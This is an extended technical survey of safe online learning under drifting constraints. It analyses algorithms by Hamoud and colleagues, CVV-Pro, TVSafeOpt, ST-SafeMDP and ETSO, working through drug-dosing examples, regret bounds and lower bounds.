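A single tightening ends the protection. If the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and then drops once to 0.7, a learner that repeats the previous limit gives one patient 0.1 too much. If the drop can come at any time and be any size, the earlier (1 − p)T lower bound on regret applies in full, because its proof requires only one possible drop.

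## How can a learner stay safe when a slowly drifting constraint is revealed after each round?

If a single limit drifts by at most δ per round, a learner can stay safe by setting each dose to the previous limit minus δ, as in the earlier dosing example. Hamoud and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) extend this idea to actions with many components and to curved constraints, and bound the regret.

### What the learner has to know

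The guarantee rests on four assumptions about the constraint:

- The learner knows the drift cap δ.
- In every round, some action satisfies g_t(x) ≤ −G.
- The learner knows one action that is safe in round 1.
- After acting, the learner sees the whole functions f_t and g_t without error.

The action set is convex with diameter R, and the losses and constraints are convex. The loss changes by at most L_f per unit of distance between actions.

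A learner can stay safe even if no single action is safe in every round. Suppose the safe doses range from 0.1 to 0.3 at first, and this range rises by 0.001 per round until it reaches 0.6 to 0.8. No dose is safe in all 500 rounds, but a learner that always gives 0.001 less than the previous round's upper limit is safe every time. Each patient gets 0.002 less than the current limit, which adds up to a shortfall of 1 over the 500 rounds.

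The cap also cannot exceed the margin, a condition that Hamoud and colleagues do not state. If the safe range is 0.4 to 0.6, the largest margin is 0.1. If the range can move by 0.15 in either direction, the next one could be 0.25 to 0.45 or 0.55 to 0.75, and no dose is safe in both cases.

### Minimising the last loss with a reserve

The simpler of the paper's two algorithms, which we can call the naive algorithm, starts with the known safe action. From then on, it picks the action x_t that minimises the previous loss f_{t−1} among all actions with g_{t−1}(x) + δ ≤ 0. The safety proof takes one line:

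g_t(x_t) ≤ g_{t−1}(x_t) + δ ≤ 0

The drift cap gives the first inequality, and the choice of x_t gives the second. The proof doesn't use the losses, so they can change in any way without affecting safety.

For strongly convex losses, Hamoud and colleagues prove a dynamic regret of order √((V_f + V_g)T). V_f is the total variation of the losses, and V_g = δT is the largest total variation that the drift cap allows for the constraints. The proof bounds the distance between the learner's action x_t and the best action x_t* of the round:

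‖x_t − x_t*‖ ≤ √((2/μ)(Δ_t + λ̂δ))

Here Δ_t is the largest change in the loss since the previous round, μ measures how strongly the losses curve, and λ̂ = L_f·R/G bounds how much loss the learner can save per unit by which the constraint is relaxed. (Because the learner solves a tightened problem, the denominator should strictly be G − δ, which makes little difference when δ is small.)

The square root makes the bound large for small changes. Near the bottom of a parabola, actions that are far apart can have almost the same loss, so a tiny change in the functions could move the best action a long way. The proof multiplies this distance by L_f, as if the loss rose at its maximum rate over the whole distance.

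### A price on danger

The naive algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem with a complicated constraint in every round. Minimising a function over a simple set, such as a ball, is usually much easier. The paper's second algorithm therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty and minimises the Lagrangian

f(x) + λg(x)

The dual variable λ ≥ 0 sets how much weight danger gets relative to the loss. When λ is zero, only the loss matters. As λ rises, the minimising action moves further inside the limit.

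After round t−1, this dual algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the action y that minimises f_{t−1}(x) + λ_{t−1}·g_{t−1}(x), using the old price.
2. It computes s = g_{t−1}(y) + δ. If s is positive, y does not keep the full reserve.
3. It sets the new price to λ_t = λ_{t−1} + γs, or to zero if this is negative. The step size γ depends on the sign of s.
4. It plays the action x_t that minimises f_{t−1}(x) + λ_t·g_{t−1}(x).

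As before, x_t is safe if g_{t−1}(x_t) + δ ≤ 0, so the new price must be high enough for x_t to keep the reserve.

When s is zero or negative, the algorithm is in a safe phase and can lower the price by a limited amount. If the slope of the constraint is at most L_g, its value at the minimising action changes by at most L_g²/μ per unit of price, so with a step size of at most μ/L_g², the new action still keeps the reserve.

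A positive s means a danger phase, in which the price has to rise far enough in a single step. The learner now needs to know that the constraint value responds to the price by at least some minimum amount. Hamoud and colleagues derive such a minimum,

μ_d = G²/(4R²(M_f + λ̂M_g)),

where M_f and M_g are upper bounds on the curvature of the losses and constraints. They show that a step size of at least 2/μ_d is enough, provided that this minimum really holds.

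In the dosing example, let the loss be (x − 2)²/2, so a higher dose is always better, and let G = 0.5. When the price λ is between 1 and 2, the minimising dose is 2 − λ. The step size can be at most 1 in a safe phase and must be at least 32 in a danger phase.

Suppose δ is 0.01, the last limit was 0.70, and the price is 1.31. The learner gives a dose of 0.69, but the limit falls to 0.69 that round. The dose is still safe but leaves no reserve, so s = 0.01. A price of 1.32 would restore the reserve, but a step size of 32 raises the price to 1.63, and the next patient gets only 0.37. If the limit stays at 0.69, s is now −0.31, and a step size of 1 lowers the price to 1.32. The patient after that gets 0.68, as under the naive algorithm.

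Using a step size of 32 in the safe phase as well would be dangerous. It would lower the price by 9.92, so the price would drop to zero and the next patient would receive the full dose of 1. A step size of 1 would have worked for both phases in this example, but only because the dose responds strongly to the price. The learner's lower bound on that response is one-sixteenth of its true value.

### From prices to losses

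The regret analysis first measures how good the learner's prices are. For each price λ, let d_t(λ) be the minimum of f_t(x) + λ(g_t(x) + δ) over all actions x. The best price maximises d_t, and the maximum equals the lowest loss possible under the tightened constraint. Dual regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between this maximum and the value of d_t at the learner's price.

A good dual variable leads to a good action, but two other effects can add regret. The learner uses the previous round's functions, which may have changed, and it may keep more reserve than it needs. Hamoud and colleagues show that these effects together add at most order √((V_f + V_g)T), so the true regret is at most of the order of the dual regret or this term, whichever is larger.

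They then bound the dual regret in each phase. In danger phases, the price error and the slope of d_t are both of order √(Δ_t + δ), so their product is of order Δ_t + δ. Summed over these phases, the regret is of order V_f + V_g. Safe phases contribute up to order √((V_f + V_g)T), so the dual algorithm has the same regret rate as the naive one.

If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, the learner can make them strongly convex by adding a small term (μ/2)‖x‖² to each one, which distorts the loss by up to μR²/2 per round. The table below gives the regret rates for the best choice of μ, where V = V_f + V_g. The last column ignores constants and assumes T = 10,000, δ = 0.001 and losses that never change, so V = 10.

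| Algorithm and losses | Regret rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Either algorithm, strongly convex losses | V^(1/2) · T^(1/2) | 316 |
| Naive algorithm, convex losses | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| Dual algorithm, convex losses | V^(1/7) · T^(6/7) | 3,700 |

The constants in the dual algorithm's bound are so large that the bound gives no useful figure for this run. With the loss (x − 1)²/2 and G = 0.5, L_f, R, μ and L_g all equal 1, and the proved bound for the naive algorithm is about 630. The dual algorithm's bound is almost a million for the safe phases alone, although no learner could lose more than 10,000 in this run. The theorem therefore describes only growth over very long runs. Hamoud and colleagues report no experiments that would show how the algorithm performs in practice.

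### Gaps in the dual algorithm's proof

The formula for μ_d assumes that the minimising action can move freely when the price changes. That assumption fails if the action is at the edge of the action set, and the dual algorithm can then be unsafe.

For example, suppose the limit is always 0.99, with δ = 0.001 and G = 0.5. The loss is (x − 0.5)²/2 at first, so the learner gives 0.5 at a price of zero. Then the loss changes permanently to (x − 2)²/2. At a price of zero, the minimising dose is now 1, the largest available. This gives s = 0.011, and a step size of 32 raises the price to 0.352. But the minimising dose stays at 1 until the price exceeds 1, so the next two patients receive 0.01 too much before the third gets a safe dose of 0.944. All of the paper's assumptions hold in this example.

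The learner knows g_{t−1}, so before acting it can check whether g_{t−1}(x_t) + δ ≤ 0 and raise the constraint's multiplier until this holds. Any multiplier of at least L_f·R/(G − δ) is large enough. The learner could closely approximate the smallest safe multiplier by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Twenty halvings shrink the range by a factor of a million, and each one needs only the easier kind of minimisation. For strongly convex losses, this would give almost the same actions as the naive algorithm.

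The regret proof has two other problems. First, it sets the initial Lagrange multiplier using the functions of round 1, which the learner has not yet seen when it first acts. The learner could instead play the known safe action in round 1 and set the multiplier afterwards. Second, the proof assumes that the tightened constraint holds with equality at the best multiplier. This is false when the constraint does not bind, for example when the best dose is 0.5 and the limit is 0.99, so the proof does not cover such rounds.

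### A smaller bound for the naive algorithm

A short argument that is not in the paper gives a much smaller regret bound for the naive algorithm. It compares losses directly, without using the distance between actions. It assumes δ ≤ G but does not need strong convexity.

1. The best action x_t* of round t satisfies g_t(x_t*) ≤ 0. By the drift cap, g_{t−1}(x_t*) ≤ δ.
2. Some action z satisfies g_{t−1}(z) ≤ −G. Let y = (1 − w)x_t* + wz with w = 2δ/(G + δ), which is at most 1 because δ ≤ G.
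3. By convexity, g_{t−1}(y) ≤ (1 − w)δ − wG = δ − w(G + δ) = −δ. The mixture y therefore meets the tightened constraint.
4. The naive algorithm picks the best such action for the previous loss, so f_{t−1}(x_t) ≤ f_{t−1}(y).
5. The distance from x_t* to y is at most wR, so f_{t−1}(y) ≤ f_{t−1}(x_t*) + w·L_f·R.
6. Replacing f_{t−1} with f_t on both sides adds at most Δ_t each time, so f_t(x_t) ≤ f_t(x_t*) + 2Δ_t + w·L_f·R.

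Adding up all rounds and allowing L_f·R for the first one gives

regret ≤ L_f·R + 2V_f + 2δT · L_f·R/(G + δ).

With T = 10,000, δ = 0.001, V_f = 0, L_f·R = 1 and G = 0.5, this bound is about 40, plus at most 1 for the first round. The earlier lower bound of δT for learners that must be certain of safety is 10. For a fixed margin and unchanging losses, both bounds grow in proportion to δT, so no algorithm can improve on the naive one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

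The weight w has a factor of 2 because the learner prepares for the constraint to tighten by δ, but the constraint may loosen by δ instead. If the constraint can tighten by at most δ and actually loosens by u_t, the same argument works with a weight of (δ + u_t)/(G + u_t). Setting δ to zero covers constraints that only loosen, even if they are not curved.

### When the losses change too much

The naive algorithm relies on the previous loss to predict the next one. If the loss alternates between −x and x, the algorithm stays safe but always gives a high dose when a low one would be better, and vice versa. V_f then grows in proportion to T, so the regret bound is useless.

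For such losses, a more realistic goal is low static regret. Liu and colleagues pursue it in their 2026 paper under the same kind of drift cap, but they also assume that one fixed action has a safety margin in every round. Their algorithm also adjusts a penalty on danger, in smaller steps when the constraint has recently changed a lot. For slow drift, they bound the static regret by order √T + δT and the hard violation by order √(δT) + δT. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, these bounds are about 110 and 13, ignoring constants. In experiments on real data from electricity scheduling and transformer loads, the algorithm's hard violation was up to 53% lower than that of methods that ignore how constraints change.

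If the learner knows δ and a safe first action, it can avoid the violation altogether without worsening its regret rate. To do this, it moves the previous action a small step in the direction that would have reduced the last loss, then projects the result onto the set where g_{t−1}(x) + δ ≤ 0. The one-line proof above shows that every action is safe.

To bound the regret, mix the best fixed safe action with the fixed margin action, giving the margin action a weight of δ/G. The mixture satisfies every tightened constraint, so a projection never moves the learner away from it. The standard analysis of gradient descent then gives a regret of at most L_f·R·√T against the mixture. The mixture itself loses at most L_f·R·δ/G per round compared with the best fixed safe action. The total is at most

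L_f·R·(√T + δT/G),

which is 120 for the same numbers. Liu and colleagues' comparison of methods gives no regret bound for the earlier paper by Hamoud and colleagues, although that paper proves one for dynamic regret.

### If the drift cap is wrong

If the constraint can tighten by η in a round but the learner keeps a reserve of only δ, the same proof gives g_t(x_t) ≤ η − δ. The overshoot never exceeds the error in the cap, but it can happen in every round. For example, if the limit falls by 0.002 per round and the learner assumes 0.001, every patient gets 0.001 too much while the decline lasts.

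Setting the cap δ too high is safer but reduces the benefit. In the example, raising δ from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the regret bound from about 40 to about 390. Once δ exceeds the margin, there may be no action that meets the tightened constraint.

The cap has to come from knowledge of the system. Hamoud and colleagues have in mind applications such as self-driving cars, where most things change continuously. If another car approaches at up to 30 metres per second and the controller acts 100 times per second, the gap closes by at most 0.3 metres between decisions. Acting twice as often would halve both this distance and the reserve. But a small cap doesn't cover sudden changes in the constraint, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

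### Learning only from violated constraints

Kolev and colleagues study a learner that sees much less. After each action, it learns the value and gradient of only the constraints that the action violates or meets exactly. If the action is strictly inside every limit, it learns nothing more about where the limits are.

Their algorithm, CVV-Pro, treats the change from one action to the next as a velocity v. The learner would like to move in the direction −∇f_t(x_t), which reduces the loss fastest. For every constraint g_i reported as violated or exactly met, however, the velocity has to satisfy

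∇g_i(x_t) · v ≤ −α·g_i(x_t).

This makes the violation shrink at a rate proportional to its size. The algorithm picks the permitted velocity v closest to the desired one and moves by η_t·v, where η_t = 1/(α√(t + 15)). It uses only the reported constraints and replaces each with a linear approximation, so it avoids projecting onto the full safe set, which can be difficult when constraints are curved.

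In the dosing example, take α = 1 and a limit that stays at 0.6. As long as the dose is below the limit, the learner raises it by η_t. Starting from zero, the first four patients get 0, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.73, so the fourth dose is 0.13 too high. From then on, the learner removes a fraction η_t of the excess each round. The excess falls below 0.01 by the sixteenth patient but never reaches zero, so every patient from the fourth onwards gets slightly too much.

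Kolev and colleagues prove that the violation in round t is at most of order 1/√t if the constraint changes by at most order 1/t in that round. This is stronger than a bound on total violation, because it rules out a large overshoot late in the run. But it still allows a violation in every round. The constants are also large. For a dose between 0 and 1, the bound is 265/√(t + 15), which is above 1 for the first 70,000 rounds.

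The static regret is of order √T against the best fixed action that satisfies the final constraint. That action may have been unsafe earlier, so the benchmark could be too demanding if the final safe set were far from the earlier ones. A geometric assumption prevents this. Whenever an action violates a constraint, the gradient there defines a flat boundary through the action, and all later safe sets must lie on the side where the constraint's linear approximation does not increase. In dosing, once 0.73 has been too high for one patient, every later limit must be 0.73 or lower.

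This assumption rules out the moving safe range in the first example. Kolev and colleagues mention wear and sensor drift as sources of slow change, but wear at a constant rate would eventually exceed the 1/t limit.

An experiment tests CVV-Pro on a game in which two players each choose a probability distribution over 100 options and share 10 limited resources. The learner tries to minimise the payoff, while its opponent plays a mixture of 80% best response and 20% random choice. Each round's constraint uses the average of the opponent's choices so far, so it changes more and more slowly. Over 4,000 rounds and five random games, regret grew roughly like √T and the largest violation shrank roughly like 1/√t, as the theory predicts.

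In a larger game with 1,000 options and 100 constraints, the share of constraints violated or exactly met peaked at 57% after four rounds and then levelled off at about 20%. The violations also became smaller. Computing each move took 0.11 seconds on average, compared with 0.18 seconds for gradient descent that projects onto the full safe set.

If the learner saw the whole constraint after each round, slow drift would allow it to stay safe in every round. Suppose the limit can move by at most 0.1/t in round t. The naive algorithm is then always safe if it keeps a reserve of 0.1/t. With G = 0.5, L_f·R = 1 and unchanging losses, the mixing argument bounds its regret over 10,000 rounds by about 3.5, plus at most 1 for the first round.

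## How can a learner stay safe when a drifting constraint is only measured with noise at the chosen action?

The algorithms of Hamoud and colleagues tighten the last constraint by the drift cap, which requires knowing that constraint's exact value at every action the learner might take next. A clinic or a robot usually gets only one noisy reading per round, at the action it has just taken. Because the constraint drifts, its information about all other actions becomes less reliable every round.

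### How long a certificate lasts

We call −g_t(x) the slack of action x, so an action is safe as long as its slack is not negative. If the learner knows that an action has a slack of 0.5 and that the constraint can tighten by at most 0.01 per round, the action is certain to stay safe for 50 rounds. After that, the learner can't rely on it unless it has measured the same action or a similar one in the meantime.

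If the constraint is fixed, a certificate that an action is safe stays valid. SafeOpt-MC, by Berkenkamp and colleagues, relies on this, as does the newer algorithm in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025).

### How many readings to average

With noisy readings, the learner has to average several of them, but under drift the older ones are out of date. Take a single patient who gets a dose every day and whose limit c_t moves by at most δ per day. Each dose gives a reading of the limit with an error of standard deviation σ. If the learner averages the last n readings, two errors remain:

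- The readings are about n/2 days old on average, so their average can lag behind today's limit by about δn/2.
- The random error of the average is σ/√n.

The sum δn/2 + σ/√n is smallest when n = (σ/δ)^(2/3), where it equals 1.5 · (σ²δ)^(1/3). With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the best window is about 22 readings. The lag is then up to 0.011 and the random error is 0.022, for a total of about 0.03. This is about thirty times the drift cap δ, the only reserve a learner needs with exact feedback.

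The calculation only illustrates the trade-off, because it leaves out the confidence factor that a safety guarantee requires. If the learner allows for three standard errors, the best window is about 45 readings and the reserve is about 0.067. A guarantee that covers all rounds together requires an even larger multiple of the standard error.

Because of the cube root, halving the error would require a drift cap eight times smaller or noise almost three times smaller.

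In this example, a reading at any dose helps estimate the limit. If actions are less closely related, the learner has to divide its readings among them. With ten unrelated actions measured in turn, the best window for each is about five readings spread over 46 days, and the error rises from 0.03 to about 0.07.

### Why slow drift makes noisy readings usable

Aggarwal's lower bounds for noisy values do not apply here, because they require a constraint that can jump in every round. With a drift cap of 0.001, the limit can move by at most 0.021 over 22 consecutive days, so swings of 0.1 in the readings must be mostly measurement error. The learner only needs to know that the noise averages zero and how large it tends to be, not its exact distribution.

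If the patient's tolerance changed by 0.1 from day to day, a drift cap of 0.001 would be wrong, and averaging would hide the days when tolerance was low.

Noise is still a disadvantage under a correct cap. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.1, and consider two sequences in which the limit was 1 until a month ago. In one, the limit is still 1; in the other, it has fallen by 0.001 per day for 31 days, including today, to 0.969.

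1. The learner has 30 readings from this period. Their means differ between the two cases by 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.030. With so much noise, the probability of any event that depends on these readings differs by at most 0.37 between the cases.
2. If the learner must be safe with 99% probability, it can exceed a dose of 0.969 today with probability at most 1% if the limit has fallen.
3. It therefore exceeds this dose with probability at most 38% if the limit has not fallen.
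4. So with probability at least 62%, it gives at least 0.031 too little to a patient who tolerates the full dose.

The expected loss is at least 0.019 per day, or about 190 over 10,000 days in which the limit never moves. With exact feedback, the corresponding lower bound was about 10.

### How TVSafeOpt works

For actions with several components and a constraint of unknown shape, the learner needs a more flexible model than a moving average. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues propose one in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, describes the constraint by a Gaussian process over both actions and time. A function called the kernel determines how closely the model relates two readings. In the paper's experiments, it is

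exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2a²)) · exp(−(t − t′)²/(2b²)),

where a and b set how far similarity extends across actions and across time. With b = 15, the correlation between a reading and the current value at the same action is 0.61 after 15 rounds, 0.14 after 30 and 0.01 after 45. Old readings thus lose their influence gradually, without a sharp cut-off at the edge of a window.

The learner also knows a limit L(t) on how much the constraint can change between rounds t and t+1 at any action. This is a drift cap that may vary over time. A second known limit, L_x, bounds how much the constraint changes per unit of distance between actions. Starting from a known set of safe actions, the algorithm repeats these steps:

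1. It uses the Gaussian process to compute an error range for the current slack of every action.
2. It widens the previous round's range by L(t−1) on both sides and keeps only the overlap with the new range.
3. It forms the new safe set. An action enters if some action in the previous safe set has a guaranteed slack of at least L_x times the distance between them, plus L(t).
4. It stops if the safe set is empty.
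5. Otherwise, it considers the safe actions that might be the best and those whose measurement might certify further actions. From these it plays the one with the widest error range, then takes noisy readings of the loss and the constraints.

In dosing, suppose yesterday's range for the limit was 0.55 to 0.65 and the drift cap L(t) is always 0.001. Widening the range by 0.001 at each end gives 0.549 to 0.651. If the Gaussian process now gives 0.53 to 0.62, the overlap is 0.549 to 0.62, and the learner can give up to 0.548. Without informative new readings, the lower end would fall by 0.001 every day, and the largest dose certified as safe would fall with it.

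The safe set can therefore shrink, unlike in SafeOpt, the fixed-constraint method that TVSafeOpt extends. The set can even become empty while safe actions still exist, if the learner can no longer certify any of them. Stopping is then harmless if the learner can withhold the drug, but a drone in mid-air needs another fallback.

### The safety theorem

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, every action in the safe set satisfies every constraint in all rounds. The error ranges must extend √β standard deviations of the Gaussian process to either side of the estimate, where

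√β = B + σ√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/p))).

Here σ bounds the noise, and B bounds the complexity of the loss and constraint functions, as measured by the kernel. γ is the most information that the readings so far could have revealed about these functions.

The proof is by induction. If the true slack was within the previous round's range, it must be within the widened range this round. With high probability, it is also within the new range from the Gaussian process, and therefore within the overlap. The final subtraction of L(t) in step 3 is not needed for the proof, but it adds a reserve that keeps each certified action safe for one more round.

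The paper requires only that the initial actions have positive slack, but its proof needs the slightly stronger assumption that their slack is at least L(0), because the algorithm starts by using L(0) as a lower bound on it.

### Why the guarantee of good performance needs a standstill

A safe learner may still perform badly. Li and colleagues bound TVSafeOpt's loss only over a stretch of rounds when neither the losses nor the constraints change. With high probability, the algorithm then finds an action within ε of the best one reachable from the initial set while keeping a reserve of ε + L̄, where L̄ is an upper bound on the sum of L(t) over the whole run.

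The proof depends on uncertainty shrinking until the safe set stops growing. If the constraint keeps moving, the learner has to keep remeasuring the same actions, and the best action may have changed by the time the learner finds it. *Time Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Experts* reports that sublinear regret is generally out of reach for time-varying Gaussian process problems, even without safety constraints. Its method achieves sublinear regret by making extra queries in each round, and the number of these queries grows only logarithmically.

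The theorem is weak even for a constraint that has stopped moving. Because L̄ covers the whole run, a cap of 0.001 per round gives a reserve of 1 over 1,000 rounds. In dosing, no new action could meet that reserve, so the theorem would compare the learner only with the best action in its initial set. The result is useful if the learner knows in advance that L(t) is almost always close to zero.

The required number of rounds k may also not exist. It must satisfy k/(βγ) ≥ C/ε², where C depends on the noise level and the number of actions the learner could certify. With the kernel above, γ grows in proportion to k because the model treats each new period as partly unknown. As a result, k/(βγ) stays below a fixed value, and no k is large enough when ε is small. The moving average has the same limitation. A learner that always averages 22 readings still has a random error of about 0.02 long after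 the drift stops.

### What TVSafeOpt achieved in simulations

In the first experiment, actions are two-dimensional and the safe region is a disc of radius 1 whose centre moves one unit away and back every 50 rounds. The measurement noise has standard deviation 0.01. Li and colleagues compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt in five runs with different initial safe sets. The best action, at the origin, is always safe, so the experiment tests whether the learner can follow a moving safe region but not a moving optimum.

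The second experiment simulates a station with three gas compressors. The learner divides the gas flow among them to keep power use low. The seven constraints shift as demand and compressor head change. Head is a measure of the energy the compressors must add to the gas. Wear gradually raises power use. The ten-run comparison includes SafeOpt and a conventional method that replaces the curved operating limits with straight lines.

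| TVSafeOpt compared with | Unsafe actions in the safe set | Share of the true safe region covered | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, moving disc | −99.99% | −21% | −67% |
| SafeOpt, compressors | −70% | −39% | +42% |
| Straight-line method, compressors | −97% | −61% | +178% |

On the disc, TVSafeOpt was safer than SafeOpt and performed better. With the compressors, where conditions changed a lot between rounds, it was safer but had 2.8 times the regret of the straight-line method.

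The first column counts the unsafe actions that an algorithm included in its safe set, whether or not it played them. TVSafeOpt included some, which the theorem allows only with small probability. But the experiments may not have met the theorem's conditions. Li and colleagues note that slope limits are hard to estimate in practice and describe a version without L(t) and L_x, which classifies an action as safe if the lower end of its error range is safe. The listed settings don't include values for these limits, which suggests that the experiments used this version. Its safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process having correct error ranges.

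### When the learner has to travel

A learner that sets a dose can switch to any other dose in the next round, but a rover has to drive to its next position and may find that the safe ground around it has disappeared. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, use a Gaussian process over position and time for this problem. Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, lets the rover enter a position only if three conditions hold:

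- The position is safe now, after subtracting the possible change since the last round.
- The rover can get there in one move from the previous safe set.
- From there, the rover can stay in or move to a position that will be safe in the next round. Since the newest data are from the previous round, the algorithm subtracts two rounds of possible change here.

Wachi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random grids of 20 × 20 positions. It never failed, while a version that ignored time failed on 36 grids. A version that modelled space and time but not their interaction failed on 25. Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

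They also simulated a solar-powered rover on a square kilometre near the Moon's south pole, where a position is safe if it gets enough sunlight. ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions, while the other two versions took 17 and 14. Every position it classified as safe was safe, but it identified only 24% of the safe positions. The simulation interpolated 200 time steps between five real images, which made the sunlight change gradually.

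The last of the three conditions covers only the next round, so a rover could drive into a sunlit area that later shrinks to nothing. The algorithm reduces this risk by giving priority to positions with high predicted safety. Wachi and colleagues also exclude hazards that appear suddenly between two steps.

With an information term of 10, 200 rounds and a failure probability of 1%, the safety theorem requires error ranges of about 1,700 standard deviations. The simulations used 1.4, so their good results are evidence of how the method performs in practice, but they don't test the theorem.

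### Restarting after a detected change

If a system stays the same for long periods and then changes abruptly, the learner could treat each period as a separate problem with a fixed constraint. ETSO, the algorithm in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023), runs SafeOpt and compares each new reading with the model's prediction. If the difference exceeds a threshold, ETSO discards the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. The trigger comes from *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022), which has no safety constraint. In a test in that paper, the trigger detected a sudden 2.5-fold increase in friction, and the algorithm adapted faster than methods that assume a constant rate of change.

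ETSO's safety proof assumes that the backup controller is safe under all conditions and that the trigger detects every relevant change. It also assumes that the setting in use when a change happens does not cause a system failure, although performance may fall below the normal safety threshold. The proof therefore does not establish safety in the round when the change happens, which no learner can protect without giving up most of the benefit.

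Holzapfel and colleagues tested ETSO by tuning a small quadcopter's position controller while changing another part of its control system. In simulation, they reduced the gains of the attitude controller, which keeps the quadcopter level, to 65% of their original values. SafeOpt crashed in all 50 runs if it kept exploring after the change, but in none if it had stopped exploring after 15 rounds. ETSO never crashed either. Much of the danger therefore came from using outdated certificates to try new settings. On real hardware, with gains reduced to 40%, each version of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs and ETSO in none. Ten runs are too few to tell much, since a method that crashes 20% of the time would complete ten runs without a crash about 11% of the time.

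Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden change. In the earlier example of a learner that averages all readings while the limit falls by 0.001 per round, the dose becomes unsafe after about 71 rounds. A trigger that fires when a reading differs from the average by more than 0.3 has only about a 50% chance of firing by round 140, and by then the learner has given about 70 overdoses.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness on the moving disc. The event-triggered method missed gradual movements, so its safe set contained 84% fewer unsafe actions than SafeOpt's, compared with 99.99% fewer for TVSafeOpt. The event-triggered method had slightly lower regret than TVSafeOpt. They could not use it on the compressors because conditions changed so much that it kept resetting until its safe set was empty.

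### If the drift limit or the kernel is wrong

The limit L(t) has to come from knowledge of the system, such as how fast a part can wear. If it is too large, the learner keeps a larger reserve than necessary. If it is too small, TVSafeOpt can be unsafe even if each new error range is correct, because step 2 keeps the old lower bound whenever it is higher than the new one.

Suppose the learner assumes a drift of at most 0.001 per round, but the limit falls by 0.002. If the limit starts at 1 and each new error range extends 0.07 to either side of the true limit, the lower bound starts at 0.93. It then falls by only 0.001 per round, so it is above the limit after about 70 rounds. The ranges stop overlapping after about 140 rounds. The learner can then see that an assumption was wrong, but it has already given about 70 unsafe doses.

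A learner can also derive the drift limit from the kernel. With the kernel above, a function with complexity at most B can change by at most about B/b per round at any action. To guarantee a drift of at most 0.001 with B = 1, the time scale b must be about 1,000 rounds. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a similar argument to avoid assuming a separate slope limit across settings. In its algorithm, each of several interacting controllers models its own changing performance over settings and time, and predicts only one step ahead. Deriving limits from the kernel requires fewer assumptions, but makes B and the kernel more important.

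If the kernel's time scale is too long, the model gives too much weight to old readings. As in Optimistically Safe OCO, the width of the error range does not depend on the values of the readings, so the range stays narrow even as the estimate becomes outdated. If the time scale is too short, the learner forgets useful data and covers less of the safe region. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) uses a kernel that makes old readings slightly less certain each round. Its algorithm violated no constraints while the system drifted but learned more slowly. Li and colleagues point out that this method needs an action known to be safe at all times, whereas TVSafeOpt needs one only at the start.

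In practice, learners rarely use error ranges as wide as the theorems require. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, finds that most applications set the width factor to a constant such as 2 or 3. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), all theoretical safety guarantees are lost when the width is set by a rule of thumb. Its remedies include computing a valid width and using the LoSBO algorithm, which certifies actions from a fixed error allowance and a known limit on the slope, without using the Gaussian process.

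LoSBO is designed for a fixed function, but the learner could adapt it to drift by subtracting δ for each round of a reading's age. If measurement errors never exceed 0.1 and δ is 0.001, a reading of 0.60 from ten rounds ago guarantees that a dose of 0.49 is safe. The guarantees from all readings hold at once, so the learner can use the highest dose they guarantee. This method needs a strict bound on the measurement error but no kernel.

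The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect future situations. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to minimise violations, though some may still occur when conditions change faster than the learner can adapt. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) combines a safety budget for the whole run with strict limits on individual actions, and can convert the remaining budget into such limits.

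A learner can control how often it is unsafe without assuming that its kernel or drift limit is correct. The algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) keeps the rate of violations below a chosen level for any constraint function, but that level cannot be zero.

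## What can be guaranteed against arbitrary constraints if some violation is allowed?

If the constraint can change arbitrarily, a learner that must be safe in every round has to give up almost all of the benefit. If some violation is allowed, a learner with exact feedback and common feasibility can keep both its regret and its hard violation far below T. However, most of the bounds don't specify which rounds are unsafe or by how much.

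### Why the benchmark has to be safe in every round

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that a learner cannot always match the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint only on average, if its own average violation also has to vanish. Sun and colleagues adapt their proof to a small game, which we can describe with two types of patients:

- A tolerant patient can take any dose. The constraint value is always −1, and a dose of x brings a benefit of x.
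- A sensitive patient tolerates at most half the full dose. The constraint value is 2x − 1, and the benefit is also 2x − 1.

The learner finds out each patient's type only after giving the dose. The adversary repeats two steps:

1. It sends sensitive patients, at least one, until the learner's average dose since the start is 3/4 or less.
2. It sends the same number of tolerant patients.

The learner has to let step 1 end, because if sensitive patients kept coming while the average dose stayed above 3/4, the average constraint value would end up at 1/2 or more.

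After each step 2, half of all patients so far have been sensitive. A full dose for everyone would have satisfied the constraint on average, because the values of +1 and −1 cancel, and the benefit would have been 1 per patient. The learner's average dose was at most 3/4 when step 1 ended, and at least half of the patients so far had been treated by that point. Even with full doses afterwards, its average dose is at most 7/8. The benefit never exceeds the dose, so the learner falls short of the benchmark by at least 1/8 per patient, or 1,250 in total if step 2 ends after 10,000 patients.

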